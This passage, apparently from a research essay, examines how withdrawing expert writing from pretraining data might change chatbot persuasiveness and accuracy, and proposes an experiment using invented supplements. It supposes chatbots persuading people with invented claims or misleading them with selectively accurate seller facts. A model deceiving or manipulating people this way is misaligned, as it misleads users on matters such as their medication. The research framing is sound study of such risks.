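They also present their result as consistent with the 76,977-person study, which they credit to a different team. But the two studies' results on training by imitation conflict. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained Llama models on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations, the models' claims became more accurate but their persuasiveness hardly changed. The most likely reason for the conflict is that the Llama models could already hold a normal conversation and follow an instruction to persuade, so they had less to learn from examples.

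The marketing text that a model imitates in pretraining is much less carefully selected than those 9,000 conversations, so a somewhat larger share of adverts in the corpus probably does little to make a capable model more persuasive. Feedback on what changed people's minds seems to help more, and developers can collect it after pretraining, whatever the corpus contained.

### Losing the facts that persuade

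The withdrawal of expert writing could still affect persuasion by reducing the supply of facts available to models. This is an inference, since none of these studies varied the amount of expert writing in the pretraining data.

Suppose a chatbot tries to convince the woman with insomnia to keep taking her prescribed pills. It makes 20 claims, of which 16 are accurate, and 8 of the accurate ones come from medical journals that have since blocked crawlers. If a later model leaves out those 8 claims, the estimate of 0.3 points per claim implies that it will move her opinion by 2.4 points less. If it replaces them with 8 invented ones, it may persuade her just as well, but the share of its claims that are accurate falls from 80% to 40%.

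A chatbot arguing for magnesium would lose much less, because the sellers' pages are still online. It could mislead people with accurate facts from those pages, or make up false ones. Losing expert text could therefore weaken honest persuasion but leave fluent, misleading persuasion intact. Even requiring models to use only accurate claims would help less without expert text, since the model could still argue well against conspiracy theories under that rule only because it had plenty of accurate material to use.

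The effect should be smallest on well-known subjects, where the facts are still available elsewhere. A chatbot that can search may also find facts missing from its training data. The 0.3-point estimate comes from political conversations and may not apply to medicine.

To test the inference, researchers could reuse the invented supplements from the calibration experiment proposed earlier. They would pretrain four copies of a model on the same general text. The first copy would also get expert pages and sellers' pages about the supplements, the second only the expert pages, the third only the sellers' pages, and the fourth neither, with neutral text replacing any missing pages. After identical post-training, each copy would try to persuade some participants of the true conclusion about a supplement and others of the false one. The researchers would compare participants' attitudes with those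 of a control group, check every claim the copies made against the invented trials, and tell participants afterwards that the supplements don't exist.

If ratings vary by about 15 points after adjusting for people's starting opinions, detecting a 2-point difference between two groups would take around 900 people in each. Eight groups and a control group would need about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth as many as in the largest study.

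If the inference is right, removing the expert pages would make the argument for the true conclusion less persuasive or less accurate, but would barely affect the argument for the false one. Removing the sellers' pages would test the original worry about marketing. If the copy trained without those pages made as many claims but persuaded fewer people, the other copies must have learned something about persuasion from the sellers' writing.
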